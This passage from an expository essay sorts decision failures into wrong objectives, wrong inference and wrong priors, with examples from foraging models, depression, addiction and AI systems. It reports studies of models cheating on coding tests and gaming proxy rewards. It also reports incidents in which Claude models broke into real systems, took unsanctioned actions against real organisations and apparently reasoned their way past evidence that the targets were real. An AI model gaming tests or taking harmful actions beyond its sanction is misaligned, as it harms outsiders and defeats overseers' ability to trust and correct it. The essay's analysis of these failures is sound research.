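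A second experiment gave the bird almost unlimited planning depth but let it see the worm only when it was standing on it. The bird also kept no record of which corridors it had already checked. The results below convert the average number of worms eaten per step into totals for 200,000 steps:

| Bird | Worms eaten in 200,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Rewarded for food only | about 2 |
| Moving at random | about 1,200 |
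| Rewarded for food and novelty | about 14,900 |
| Able to remember where it had looked | about 23,100 |

In the best mix, novelty had nearly seven times the weight of food. This objective badly misstates what the designer wanted, but replacing it with the designer's own would have cut the catch from about 14,900 worms to two. Someone using the replacement test would wrongly take this as evidence that the objective was sound and the designer's goal was faulty, unless they also considered repairing the bird's memory.

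Finding the right mix required simulating many lifetimes in the same environment, which a designer may not be able to do. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) presents a method that adjusts the reward during the agent's lifetime, using the agent's experience.

The results are also relevant to the idea that human appetites are proxies for survival and reproduction. An animal that cannot work out how a meal will affect its number of descendants may leave more of them if it simply wants to eat. Langosco and colleagues make a similar point about agents with limited experience or computing power.

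A planning shortcut can also compensate for an inaccurate model of the world. Nan Jiang, Alex Kulesza, Satinder Singh and Richard Lewis showed in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (2015) that an agent with a model learned from limited data can do better by planning over a shorter period than the one its designer cares about. Planning over a longer period gives the agent more plans to choose from, and so more chances to pick one that looks good only because the model is wrong.

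Suppose an agent can take a safe option worth 1 or one of several risky plans that are all worth 0. Its estimate of each plan's value has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. If it considers two plans, the better-looking one seems to be worth 0.56 on average and has a 29% chance of looking better than the safe option. If it looks ten steps ahead and considers 1,024 plans, the best-looking one seems to be worth about 3.2 on average, and the agent will almost certainly choose it. A faster computer would make this agent's choices worse by letting it consider more plans. More data would reduce the errors in its model and make longer planning worthwhile.

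### When better reasoning exposes a wrong objective

Weak planning can also keep a wrong objective from doing much harm. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained AI systems on nine deliberately flawed rewards in simulations of road traffic, a COVID epidemic, blood sugar control and a video game. They compared more and less capable systems, mainly by varying the size of the neural network.

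In one traffic simulation, a network controlled cars joining a motorway. The true aim was to keep journeys short, but the reward measured average speed. Small networks let the cars merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped the cars before they could join, which can earn a higher reward. Suppose one merging car slows twenty others from 50 to 45 miles an hour and then travels at 45 itself. The average speed is 45. If the car stops and the others continue at 50, the average rises to 47.6, although the stopped car never arrives.

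The five cases of reward hacking that Skalse and colleagues cite come from these experiments. In each, greater capability lowered the true reward, and in four it fell suddenly when the system passed a certain size and switched to a different strategy. Tests on smaller systems would have given little warning. The proxy and the true reward were positively correlated in most cases, even where hacking occurred. Pan and colleagues tried several ways to detect the harmful strategies automatically, but each did little better than chance on at least one task.

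In the other four cases, more capability did no such harm. One reward in the video game was for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, but the true aim was a high score. Larger networks flew better and so passed more checkpoints, which also raised the score. A better planner makes a wrong objective more harmful only if the best ways to pursue that objective conflict with the true aim.

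Evidence on newer language models is mixed, partly because researchers measure different things. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave models coding tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. More capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. GPT-5, the strongest model in the study, cheated on 76% of one set of tasks from real software projects but on only 2.9% of a set of shorter programming problems.

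*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite pattern on 30 tasks that a model could complete honestly. The models could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together. Nearly all models did well on the visible tests, but stronger models lost fewer points on the hidden ones. No model completely closed the gap between the two scores, and letting the agents search for longer did not reliably reduce it. *SpecBench* uses this gap to measure reward hacking, but a weak model that honestly builds each feature and cannot make them work together would show the same gap. Stronger models' smaller gaps may therefore partly reflect greater skill.

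These results are compatible if capability has two effects. A stronger model has less need to cheat on tasks it can do honestly, but it may be better at cheating on tasks it can't. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), which tested eight models on twenty tasks, fits this account because more models tended to cheat on harder tasks. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found that in one environment, visible hacking appeared only above a certain model size, and only in models that could predict what the scorer would accept. Instruction-tuned models predicted this better than their untuned versions, but safety training partly stopped them from using that ability to cheat.

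Training may therefore matter as much as capability. On the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5% of tasks and never exploited a shortcut, while GPT-4o, a weaker model, completed 79.5% and exploited shortcuts in 0.9% of cases. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of such tests, notes that the model with the benchmark's highest exploit rate is a version of DeepSeek-V3 with further reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-V3 itself had a rate of only 0.6%. The review calls this suggestive but draws no conclusion about any general effect of model size.

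Anthropic's models have improved on several of these tests. *EvilGenie* (2025) found no significant trend in reward hacking over time across all developers, but found less of it in Anthropic's more capable reasoning models. *Coding or Cheating?* concludes that recent Claude models no longer have the problems users reported with early ones. That conclusion may hold only for tasks like the ones it tested, since Claude Fable 5.2 still cheated often in the environment that peralice built.

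In the models that Eshuijs and colleagues trained, the effect of size on harmful behavior depended on the setting. When the model acted as a life coach and the prompt described the user as easily influenced, larger models encouraged harmful actions less. The rank correlation with size was −0.84, where −1 would mean that every larger model did better than every smaller one. When the model was a general assistant and had to infer from a message's wording who wanted approval, larger models encouraged harmful actions more, with a correlation of +0.81. Further experiments linked the reversal to the model's role and to how it could identify susceptible users. The largest model had only 14 billion parameters, so the pattern may not hold for today's leading systems.

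### The depression spiral

Depression may involve a loop in which each fault sustains the others. Sadness, low energy and a loss of pleasure are common, usually pass, and may be useful in difficult times. Huys and colleagues (2015) examined how these symptoms could turn into a lasting disorder, and traced most of the problems to model-based reasoning, which uses a model of the world to look ahead. Adams, Huys and Roiser (2015), in *Computational Psychiatry*, suggest that a prior belief in helplessness or a failure to prune unpleasant lines of thought could make such reasoning too pessimistic.

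The forager illustrates how a loop might form. Suppose the season is good and the animal gives this a probability of 0.7. It values trying at 0.24, so it forages. Then a spell of low mood lowers the pleasure of success from 1 to 0.5. Trying is now worth 0.62 × 0.5 − 0.38 = −0.07, so the forager rests.

While the animal rests, it dwells on an old failure and counts it again as if it were new evidence. This divides the odds of a good season by four and lowers its belief in one from 0.7 to 0.37. When its mood recovers and success is worth 1 again, it values trying at −0.16, so it still rests. Its low mood has gone, but the lowered belief now keeps it from the experience that would correct that belief.

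One success would bring the forager's belief back to 0.7, and it would start foraging again. If it had counted the old failure twice more instead of once more, its belief would have fallen to 0.13, and it would need two successes to recover. The more often it counts the same failure, the more successes it needs and the less likely it is to look for them.

Researchers have tested some parts of this account in people. In *Effects of subclinical depression on prefrontal–striatal model-based and model-free learning*, Heo, Sung and Lee (2021) gave 63 people a task in which two successive choices led to coins. Those with more symptoms of depression earned less (a correlation of −0.58), and their choices were further from the best strategy. Their choices were also less consistent, which may explain some of the loss without pessimism. The task required a choice at every stage, so nobody could avoid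 it as a depressed person might avoid an invitation. Heo and colleagues measured symptoms and choices without changing either, so the results do not show which affects the other.

Evidence on the other links is uneven. The slot-machine study linked hopelessness to expecting less control, but the pruning experiment found no difference between depressed and healthy volunteers. The fox model shows that avoidance can make pessimism last, but not how often this happens in depression.

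None of these studies tests the whole loop, which would require changing one link and following the same people over time to see whether the others change. Behavioural activation, a therapy that helps people plan and carry out rewarding activities, is one way to do this. If the account is right, patients should first have more good experiences, then become more optimistic about similar activities, and then start to seek them out without prompting. If they became more optimistic before their experiences improved, something other than new evidence would have to explain the recovery.

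## Telling the three failures apart

The replacement test requires being able to see a system's objective, inference and prior, and to swap them one at a time. A psychiatrist or an AI company usually has much less information, often only a record of what the system did. Different faults can produce the same record, and sometimes a longer record doesn't help tell them apart.

### Beliefs that would justify the behaviour

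The *complete class theorem*, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, shows how easy it is to find beliefs that would justify a given way of behaving. A decision rule assigns an action to every piece of evidence the decision-maker might receive. A rule is *admissible* if no other rule does at least as well in every state of the world and better in at least one. If there are finitely many states and all losses are finite, every admissible rule is the best rule for some prior. Conversely, a rule is admissible if it is the best rule for a prior that gives every state some probability.

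The theorem counts random choices as rules. Abram Demski's essay *Complete Class* (2018) gives an example with two possible worlds. One action is worth 2 in either world, another is worth 1 in the first world and 10 in the second, and a third is worth 10 in the first and 1 in the second. No prior makes the first action the best choice, even though it looks like a safe compromise. Tossing a coin between the other two is worth 5.5 on average in both worlds, so the first action is not admissible.

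With infinitely many states, the theorem can fail. Suppose a quantity could be any number, and a scientist estimates it by reporting a single noisy reading unchanged. This rule is admissible under the usual measure of error, but no prior makes it best, because any prior would pull the estimate towards the values it makes more likely. *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (Duanmu and Roy, 2016) proves a version that holds when the states fill a bounded range, such as success rates from 0 to 100%, and each rule's expected loss varies continuously with the state. Under these conditions, a rule is best for some prior exactly when no other rule beats it by a fixed margin in every state.

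The foragers have only two states, so the simple version applies. Resting is admissible because it does better than trying in a bad season, and any prior probability of a good season below 0.5 justifies it. An observer who sees one animal rest once can therefore always explain it as pessimism.

A longer record can rule this out. The forgetful forager uses only its latest outcome, so it rests after three successes followed by a failure, and tries after three failures followed by a success. With the true payoffs, the first choice requires prior odds of a good season below 1 to 16 and the second requires odds above 16 to 1, so no prior fits both. The rule is also inadmissible, because another rule does better in both good and bad seasons. After four attempts, the forgetful forager gains 0.48 on average in a good season and loses 0.12 in a bad one, while a forager that tries only after at least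 three successes gains 0.49 and loses 0.02.

This suggests that the animal's inference is at fault only if the animal shares the observer's view of how seasons work. Suppose a forager believes that the season switches with probability 0.4 after every attempt. Its belief just before each outcome then lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and any single outcome can carry it across 0.5. Given that belief, the forager is correct to go by the latest outcome alone, and it makes the same choices as the forgetful forager. Bruckner and colleagues describe both possibilities in people, with some learning biases coming from sound inference based on wrong assumptions about the environment and others from approximations that save effort.

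### Probability multiplied by utility

A different belief can also change a choice in the same way as a different objective, because the choice depends only on the product of each state's probability and an action's value in that state.

Suppose a doubtful forager gives a good season a probability of 0.25 and scores outcomes correctly. A worried forager gives it 0.5 but counts every gain and loss in a bad season three times. Trying is worth 0.25 × 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.6 = −0.3 to the doubtful animal and 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 1.8 = −0.6 to the worried one. The two values will have the same sign whatever evidence about the season both animals see, so their choices will never differ. Both try when successes outnumber failures and rest otherwise.

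*Observing the Observer (I)* (Daunizeau, den Ouden and colleagues, 2010) states the general problem for experiments on people, which is that a person's choices always fit more than one combination of beliefs and losses.

Moutoussis and colleagues give a more everyday example. One button delivers a piece of jellied eel four times in ten, another delivers it six times in ten, and a person presses them equally often. The person may understand the odds but not care for eel, or may love eel but be unable to work out the odds. Someone used to rigged machines might expect every button to deliver eel equally often, whatever the recent results. Even if the person slightly preferred the better button, it would be hard to tell these explanations apart with many models of choice, because they multiply the value of the prize by a measure of how consistently the person acts on value. Doubling one and halving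 the other leaves the predictions unchanged.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a broader result. They call whatever turns an objective into behaviour a *planner*. It includes a person's biases, shortcuts and false beliefs, so it covers both the wrong solution and the wrong environment. Even if an observer knows exactly what someone would do in every situation, for any objective there is a planner that turns it into that behaviour. The proof uses a planner that produces the behaviour whatever the objective is.

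A forager that always rests may have no preferences and rest automatically. It may also plan perfectly and want only to rest, or hate resting more than anything and always choose what it hates most. An AI assistant trying to serve this animal could not safely assume any one of these explanations. Whatever the assistant did, its shortfall would be at least half the largest possible under some objective consistent with the animal's behaviour.

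Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out the odd accounts of the resting forager. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the objective. Any such pair has to generate the behaviour, so its description cannot be much shorter than a description of the behaviour itself. The odd accounts add only a few instructions to that description, such as "score 1 for doing this and 0 for anything else", so they are close to the simplest possible. Reversing both the objective and the planner also takes few instructions, so a person's real objective and its exact opposite are about equally simple.

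### Testing the premises

The theorem generously assumes that the observer knows all of a person's behaviour, which makes the result stronger. That behaviour includes how the person responds to good news, extra time or therapy. Experiments that change a person's circumstances can therefore get around the theorem only with a further assumption, such as that reliable news about the season changes an animal's beliefs but not its tastes.

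The choice of programming language matters because one could invent a language in which the true explanation is a single symbol and every rival is very long. Armstrong and Mindermann restrict their result to "reasonable" languages, in which picking the largest of several scores or reversing a sign takes little code. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language, but ordinary programming languages meet this condition, so the premise seems safe.

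They also conjecture that the explanation people would endorse is more complex than the odd ones. A full account of human bias would have to explain, for example, why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Judgements of what is rational also vary between cultures, and people sometimes change theirs after hearing an argument. But a brain may contain separate parts that work like an objective and a planner. The shortest description of its behaviour might then include those parts, so the true explanation would add little complexity. This would weaken the conjecture, but the inference would still fail because the true explanation would only be as simple as its rivals.

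The premise most open to challenge is that any planner is possible. Few biologists would take seriously a fox that always does what it hates most, because such animals would soon die out. But ruling it out requires an assumption about how evolution shapes goals, which we can't get from the fox's choices alone. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that such assumptions can work. People constantly judge what others want and where they have gone wrong, and they often agree, so they must share assumptions beyond a preference for simple explanations. For example, most of us assume that someone who runs for a train and swears when it leaves wanted to catch it.

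In an experiment, researchers can make their assumptions explicit. Daunizeau and colleagues specify in advance what form a person's beliefs and losses might take and which parameter values are plausible. They then estimate the beliefs and losses from the person's responses and compare models. The method can give a unique answer, but that answer may be wrong if none of the models is close to the truth.

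Watching someone learn can reveal preferences that their settled habits do not. In *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, Giles and Chan (2020) imagine two buttons that each give an apple half the time and a banana half the time. Someone who knows these odds has no reason to prefer either button, so their choices reveal nothing about their taste in fruit. After getting an apple, a beginner who doesn't know the odds will tend to press the same button again if they prefer apples and switch buttons if they prefer bananas.

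Giles and Chan also tried this in simulations with four possible objectives that all led to the same settled behaviour. An observer who watched a settled agent still found the four equally likely, while one who watched a fairly consistent learner for long enough identified the right one. But the observer needed to know that the agent was learning. In a small grid world with 25 possible objectives, an observer who mistook a learner for a settled agent, or the reverse, gave the true objective a final probability barely above the initial 4%. Mistakes about the details of the learning method usually did much less damage.

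Moutoussis and colleagues recommend asking people about their experience as well as observing their choices. A person can say that they dislike eel. Their answer is useful only if they are honest and know their own mind. This is again an assumption about people, though often a reasonable one. Brain recordings also provide data beyond choices, but interpreting them requires a theory of which signal represents value and which represents belief.

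### Three interventions on three foragers

Under assumptions like these, a tester can tell the fearful, forgetful and pessimistic foragers apart. All three are resting although the season is good. The tester can prove to an animal that the season is good, give it time to review all its past attempts, or arrange two successes without loss to the animal. The table gives the value of trying after each intervention.

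| Forager | Certain that the season is good | Time to review the evidence | Two free successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fearful | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Forgetful | 0.6 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| Pessimistic | 0.6 | −0.48 | 0.17 |

If the foragers are certain that the season is good, the forgetful and pessimistic ones go out. The fearful one still stays home, because it already knew the season was good. Giving the foragers time to review their past attempts helps only the forgetful one, which can find three successes it had overlooked. The pessimistic forager has no past attempts in its new home to review.

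The free successes get both of these animals foraging, so the tester has to watch their later behavior to tell them apart. Suppose each then has another success followed by a failure. The pessimistic forager has seen three successes and one failure, gives a good season a probability of 0.64, and keeps foraging. The forgetful forager considers only the failure and goes back to resting.

The tester could still misread these results in two cases. A forager that wrongly expects only 40% of attempts to succeed in a good season would still not forage after proof that the season is good, so it would look like the fearful forager. To separate them, the tester would have to convince both that the true rate is 80%, after which only the mistaken one would start foraging. A worried forager that overweights outcomes only in bad seasons would respond to proof of a good season as a pessimistic one does,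 so the tester might wrongly conclude that only its prior was at fault.

Giving a system extra time is also an imperfect test of inference. It reveals a shortcut only if the system can abandon that shortcut when it has more time, and people's pruning at large losses looked more like a reflex. A system that does no better with more time may have a wrong prior or objective, or it may still be using the same bad shortcut.

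### Changing the prior or the cost

The doubtful and worried foragers made the same choices after any evidence, but new information about how often good seasons occur could make their choices differ. Suppose both learn, before any attempt, that six seasons in ten are good. Trying is then worth 0.12 to the doubtful forager and −0.36 to the worried one, so only the doubtful forager tries.

Sohn and Jazayeri (2021), in *Validating model-based Bayesian integration using prior–cost metamers*, used such pairs to test whether people have separate internal models of priors and costs. Prior–cost metamers are different combinations of a prior and a cost for errors that have the same best policy. The name comes from colour science, where metamers are different mixtures of light that look identical. The researchers switched people from one combination to another. Someone who has learned by trial and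 error which responses work has nothing to change after the switch, but someone with separate models of the prior and the cost has to revise both, and their responses may drift away from the best policy in the meantime.

Bayesian theory had long explained behaviour in both tasks. The results supported the theory when people judged intervals of time, but not when visual feedback was rotated relative to their movements. So the theory's good fit to people's settled behaviour had not been enough to show that they were using a prior and a cost. In a task like the second, the question of whether the prior or the cost is wrong may have no answer.

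A real prior about one's own actions should also carry over across tasks. Granwald, Dayan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A task-invariant prior explains trial-by-trial active avoidance behaviour*, in which 279 adults played two games online. In one, a robber demanded their tips, and they could hand them over or pay to fight for them. In the other, a factory machine was breaking down, and they could let it fail or pay to try to repair it. Each robber or machine had its own hidden chance of success, from about 8% to 92%, and appeared four to eight times in a row. Early choices therefore depended heavily on people's prior expectations, and later ones showed how they learned.

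In both games, acting is worthwhile if the chance of success multiplied by the amount at stake exceeds the cost. With tips of 100 and a cost of 25, people should fight the robbers if they expect to win more than 25% of the time. A distorted objective could raise this threshold in one game but not the other. Someone who sees the money they keep as a gain and feels losses twice as strongly will fight only if they expect to win more than 40% of the time. In the factory game every outcome is a loss, so doubling them all doesn't change the choice. This person would therefore be more passive with robbers than with machines, whereas someone who generally expects their efforts to fail would be too passive in both games.

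A Bayesian model with one prior for both games fitted people's choices best. The estimates of each person's prior were reliable, and people with more optimistic priors reported slightly more positive feelings. This is good evidence that many people bring a general expectation about their actions to new situations. It does not show that a bad history produced the pessimistic priors. The participants also came from an online pool, not a clinic. People may also underuse what they already know, since *Are we really Bayesian?* found that they transfer knowledge to new conditions less well than an ideal reasoner would.

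Measures of inference can depend heavily on the task. *Widely used bandit tasks elicit diverging belief updating phenotypes in healthy adults* (Kiely, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 120 people with no known disorder. Some tasks were slot-machine games, and others required people to infer what was happening without a reward after each choice. The best option could change without warning in all of them. The best strategy was to revise beliefs quickly when uncertain and more slowly when confident, and people came close to it in four of the six task versions.

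In the slot-machine game with losses instead of gains, 31 of 53 people sensibly revised their beliefs most when they were least confident. The other 22 did the reverse and earned less as a result. Averaged together, the two groups seemed to revise their beliefs at the same pace regardless of confidence. Both patterns also appeared in a game with two machines instead of three, but there the reversal barely reduced earnings. Researchers who gave patients only the loss version might mistake the reversed pattern for a symptom, although two in five healthy people show it.

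Granwald and colleagues measured what people expect from acting, while Kiely and colleagues measured how fast people revise their beliefs, so their results do not conflict. A person could bring the same expectation to every task and still learn differently when the outcomes are losses. Diagnosing a fault of inference therefore requires testing people on several tasks, with a healthy comparison group for each.

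### Parts of a therapy as tests

Treatments can also serve as experiments if researchers know which part of the decision process each one changes. Cognitive behavioural therapy combines several techniques, so when someone improves after a full course, it is hard to tell which one helped or how. In *Different components of cognitive-behavioral therapy affect specific cognitive mechanisms*, Agnes Norbury and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned people to brief versions of individual components and measured the effects with decision tasks and computational models.

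A goal-setting exercise based on behavioural activation made people less sensitive to effort when deciding whether to work for a reward. An exercise in questioning one's interpretations made people less likely to blame themselves for everyday misfortunes. Neither exercise affected the other's measure. This pattern is more informative than a single improvement, because a general lift in mood or a wish to please the researchers would probably have changed both measures.

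Sensitivity to effort belongs mainly to the objective, since it determines how heavily effort counts against a reward. Self-blame is closer to the faulty rule of the person who concluded from a rejected paper that they were worthless. A clinician might therefore try one component with a patient and check whether the expected measure changes and the symptoms improve. If the measure changes but the patient feels no better, the part of the process that component targets was probably not the main problem. Improvement is harder to interpret, since changing the objective can also help someone whose main problem is pessimism.

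### Models that thought they were in a simulation

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents that together make a hard case for all these methods. Claude models broke into real systems after discounting evidence that they were not in the simulation their instructions described. The same outside partner had built all four tests, and a configuration error had connected the models to the internet.

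If the fault was in the prior, the models weighed the evidence properly but started out too sure that nothing was real. Suppose a model begins with odds of 999 to 1 in favour of a simulation, because it has seen many exercises and its instructions describe another. A clue that is 20 times as likely in the real world reduces the odds only to about 50 to 1. A second, independent clue of the same strength reduces them to about 2.5 to 1, and a third makes reality about eight times as likely as a simulation. If this diagnosis is right, we would expect a model to stop once it has enough clues, and to give them the same weight whichever conclusion would let it finish the task.

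If the failure was in inference, the models missed clues or didn't combine them. They should then also overlook evidence that would help them finish the task, and a prompt to review all the evidence so far before acting should often correct the mistake.

If the objective was at fault, the models gave too much weight to completing the task and too little to harming outsiders. A model with this fault might carry on even when certain that the target was real. It might also reason in a biased way, dismissing clues only when accepting them would mean stopping. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) favours this kind of diagnosis. The company blames "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task, as well as failures in its own security.

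The models' actions are not enough to distinguish between these explanations, because probability and utility again affect behavior only through their product. Suppose finishing the task is worth 1 to a model. The expected harm is 0.2 whether the model gives a 0.2% chance that the target is real and scores the harm at 100, or gives a 20% chance and scores the harm at 1. Either way, the model continues, because the expected harm is less than the value of finishing.

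The models' written reasoning gives some help in telling the failures apart. According to Open Magazine's *CLAUDE FOUND THE INTERNET*, an older Claude model continued its attack after suspecting that the target was real. This is evidence that a false belief was not the whole explanation, since even a modest suspicion should stop a system that cares enough about the possible harm. But the suspicion may have been too slight to stop even such a system, and a model's written reasoning may not fully reflect how it reached its decision.

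Anthropic can say with more confidence how rare such incidents were than why these four happened. It searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged, and found no other cases as serious. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes the company's warning that the first three incidents were "not part of a controlled, experimental comparison". The models, targets and available clues all differed, so any of these differences could explain why one model behaved better than another.

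Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a separate incident, in which the UK's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, so a configuration error cannot explain these actions, although the model could still have mistaken real people for part of the exercise. The other 34 runs had no such actions, so the outcome probably also depended on what the model came across or how its reasoning happened to develop.

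Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the Institute disagree about whether this was due to improved training or to the models' awareness that they were being evaluated. A model that believes it is in a test has less reason to be careful if it thinks its targets are simulated, but more reason if it thinks someone is grading its conduct.

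To narrow the possibilities, researchers could recreate each incident in a sealed environment and restart the model at the point where it met the first clue. In some runs they would give it proof that the target was real, and in others they would ask it to review the evidence before acting. In a third set, the model could finish the task only by concluding that the target was real. There, a model with a wrong prior should be as slow to accept the clues as before, while one that reasons towards whatever lets it finish should accept them readily. But the researchers would have to convince a model inside a sealed test that it was dealing with the real world, and newer models are getting better at recognising tests.

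## Whether three is the right number

Every test for telling the three failures apart assumes there are three. Some theorists have tried to reduce them to one, while researchers who classify the errors of patients or AI agents have used five, nine or ten categories.

### Turning an objective into a prior

The case for a single class of failure comes from *active inference*, a theory of the brain pioneered by the neuroscientist Karl Friston. It holds that animals act to make their sensations match their predictions. For example, a fish predicts that it will be in water. Lying on a riverbank is very improbable given that prediction, so the fish thrashes until it is back in the river. *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors* (Friston and Ao, 2011) concludes that prior expectations can replace rewards in a theory of adaptive behaviour, because they lead agents to seek out the valuable states they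 expect to be in.

To translate an objective into a prior, give each outcome a probability that rises with its utility:

prior probability of an outcome = e^utility / (sum of e^utility over all outcomes)

The forager's scores of 1 for a success, 0 for a rest and −1 for a failure become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The logarithms of these probabilities differ from the original scores only by a constant, so a forager that picks the action with the highest expected log probability behaves exactly as before. The same conversion turns the fearful forager's wrong objective, which scores a failure at −5, into a wrong prior, which gives failure a probability of only 0.002.

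One can redescribe faulty inference in a similar way, since a forager that believes the season keeps switching makes the same choices as the forgetful one. *Optimal inference with suboptimal models* (Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2015) cites the complete class theorem to support this, and argues that patients who choose badly may be reasoning optimally from a poor model of the world. The paper notes that measuring how far a patient's earnings fall short of the best possible does not explain the shortfall, but comparing the beliefs that could have produced it might.

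### Addiction in a simulated game

Their example is addiction, which they simulated with a "limited offer" game. A player holds an offer of 9 to 35 pence and decides at each step whether to take it or wait. If the player waits, the offer may rise to 80 pence, disappear or stay the same. As the wait gets longer, the offer becomes more likely to disappear and less likely to rise.

Suppose a player holds 20 pence with one step left, and the chance of a rise to 80 pence is 20%. If the chance of losing the offer is 30%, waiting is worth 0.2 × 80 + 0.5 × 20 = 26 pence. If the chance of losing it is 70%, waiting is worth only 0.2 × 80 + 0.1 × 20 = 18 pence. A player who underestimates that chance will therefore wait when taking the money would be better.

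Schwartenbeck and colleagues ran 256 simulated games, varying two of the player's beliefs to see when it took the offer. The first was *precision*, the player's confidence that its plan will succeed. Players with low precision acted more erratically and took the offer early, while those with high precision waited longer. The second was the danger of losing the offer, and players who thought the danger was low also waited longer. Schwartenbeck and colleagues suggest that people with addictions have low precision, which makes them impulsive, and underestimate the danger, which makes them take risks. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder might also take the offer early, but because they overestimate the danger, in which case their timing should vary less.

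The simulation shows that these beliefs could produce such choices, but no patients took part, so it does not show that people with addictions hold them. The model also kept something much like an objective. The researchers had earlier fitted it to healthy volunteers, estimating how strongly each person responded to differences in money, as well as each person's precision and sense of danger. Precision is close to what other models treat as the randomness of a person's choices. Schwartenbeck and colleagues call it a belief because their simulated players revise it at every step and can work out its best value.

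### Why the translation leaves the differences in place

A preference written as a probability still differs from a forecast. The translated forager "expects" to succeed 67% of the time. Ten failures in a row should lower its forecast of success, but if they also lowered the 67%, a hungry animal would want food less because it had failed to find any. Active inference models therefore need one set of probabilities for what the agent thinks will happen and another for what it wants. *Active Inference* (2026) states that the framework deliberately keeps the two separate, and it traces unexpected behaviour to mistaken beliefs, unusual preferences or wrong assumptions in the model.

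Preferences in these models can change through learning. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) describes one method that learns them from simulations of an expert. This differs from learning about the season from a run of failures, because an expert's behaviour is evidence of what to want. Anyone trying to repair the system still has to know which set of probabilities is wrong.

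Beyond notation, the theory differs from expected utility in one respect, which could be tested. In the version Schwartenbeck and colleagues describe, the agent minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the outcomes it predicts and the ones it prefers, which gives it a bonus for uncertain outcomes. In a good season the fearful forager values trying at −0.2, but the uncertainty of an 80% chance of success adds 0.50, so it would go out. This bonus would not turn desires into beliefs, though.

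Inference itself can also break down. A woman with dementia may ask where her husband is, hear that he is at work, and ask again five minutes later. Most likely, she has forgotten the answer. She could instead be reasoning perfectly from a belief that people's whereabouts change every few minutes, but then learning her husband's regular hours should stop the questions. Moutoussis and colleagues agree that utility is, mathematically, just another kind of belief, yet they still list cognitive impairment as a separate point of breakdown. Reducing everything to priors is possible in principle, but it discards the information needed to choose a repair.

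### Faults that might need a fourth class

A learner may never have considered the true explanation. Suppose a man with palpitations knows of only two possibilities and, before taking the palpitations into account, gives serious heart disease a 1% chance and nothing being wrong a 99% chance. If palpitations have a probability of 0.5 with heart disease and 0.001 when nothing is wrong, he should put the chance of heart disease at 83%. Now suppose he learns that one person in five in his position has a form of anxiety that also causes palpitations half the time. The chance of heart disease falls to about 5%. Moutoussis and colleagues similarly suggest that ignorance of the harmless causes of palpitations can set the stage for panic.

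In Bayes' rule, an unconsidered explanation has a prior of zero. If the man's past never supplied the idea, this case fits the wrong environment. If a system dropped the idea to save computation, it fits the wrong solution. The repair is unusual because more palpitations would only strengthen the man's mistake, so he needs someone to tell him about anxiety.

Faulty hardware can cause any of the three failures. A drug that acts on the brain's reward signal corrupts the objective, a damaged memory corrupts inference, and undetected drift in a sensor makes the system's likelihoods wrong. What a brain learns can also become fixed in its hardware. Moutoussis and colleagues give the example of a childhood accent, which the brain learns correctly and then can hardly change. They write that, for an adult who needs to speak a new language like a native, development has in a broad sense "damaged" the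 brain. They see no firm line between a diseased decision system and a maladapted one.

Slips are different because a person may know the facts, want the right thing, work out the best action and still press the wrong button. Moutoussis and colleagues note that people do not choose £5 over nothing every time, because their attention lapses. Researchers can separate such lapses from ordinary inconsistency, which becomes less common as the gap in value between two options grows. Someone who stops paying attention on 4% of trials and then picks at random will choose nothing over £5 on 2% of trials, and would choose nothing over £5,000 just as often.

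AI agents make comparable errors. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists "action mismatch", where an agent picks a tool or action that contradicts its own reasoning. Correcting the objective, the inference or the prior would not prevent a true slip, so slips need a separate class for faults of execution. But not every mismatch is a slip, because an agent's written reasoning may not reflect how it chose. A system that could check its actions with little effort but doesn't has also taken a bad shortcut.

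Other agents can exploit a system only through a weakness it already has. A fraudster may rely on the victim's accurate experience that messages from the boss are usually genuine. Microsoft's chatbot Tay became offensive because the people who talked to it gave it bad examples to learn from. Schulz and Dayan discuss adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered very slightly to make a neural network fail. They suggest that gambling and social media companies profit from similar weaknesses in people.

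Opponents don't require a fourth class of failure, but they change how we should judge a shortcut, because one that does very well on average can still be a failure once someone is looking for its mistakes. Suppose a spam filter misjudges one message in a million. Ordinary senders will hardly ever write such a message, but a spammer who finds one can send it a million times.

The threefold division also assumes a single decision-maker with a single objective. Redish (2021) reports in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective* that current theories instead describe each person as several decision systems competing for control. That would explain why people keep taking a drug while sincerely saying they want to stop. Each system could then have its own wrong objective, poor approximations or misleading priors. Letting the wrong system take control would be a further fault, but it fits under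 approximate inference, because choosing which procedure to use is part of working out what to do.

### How other divisions sort the same cases

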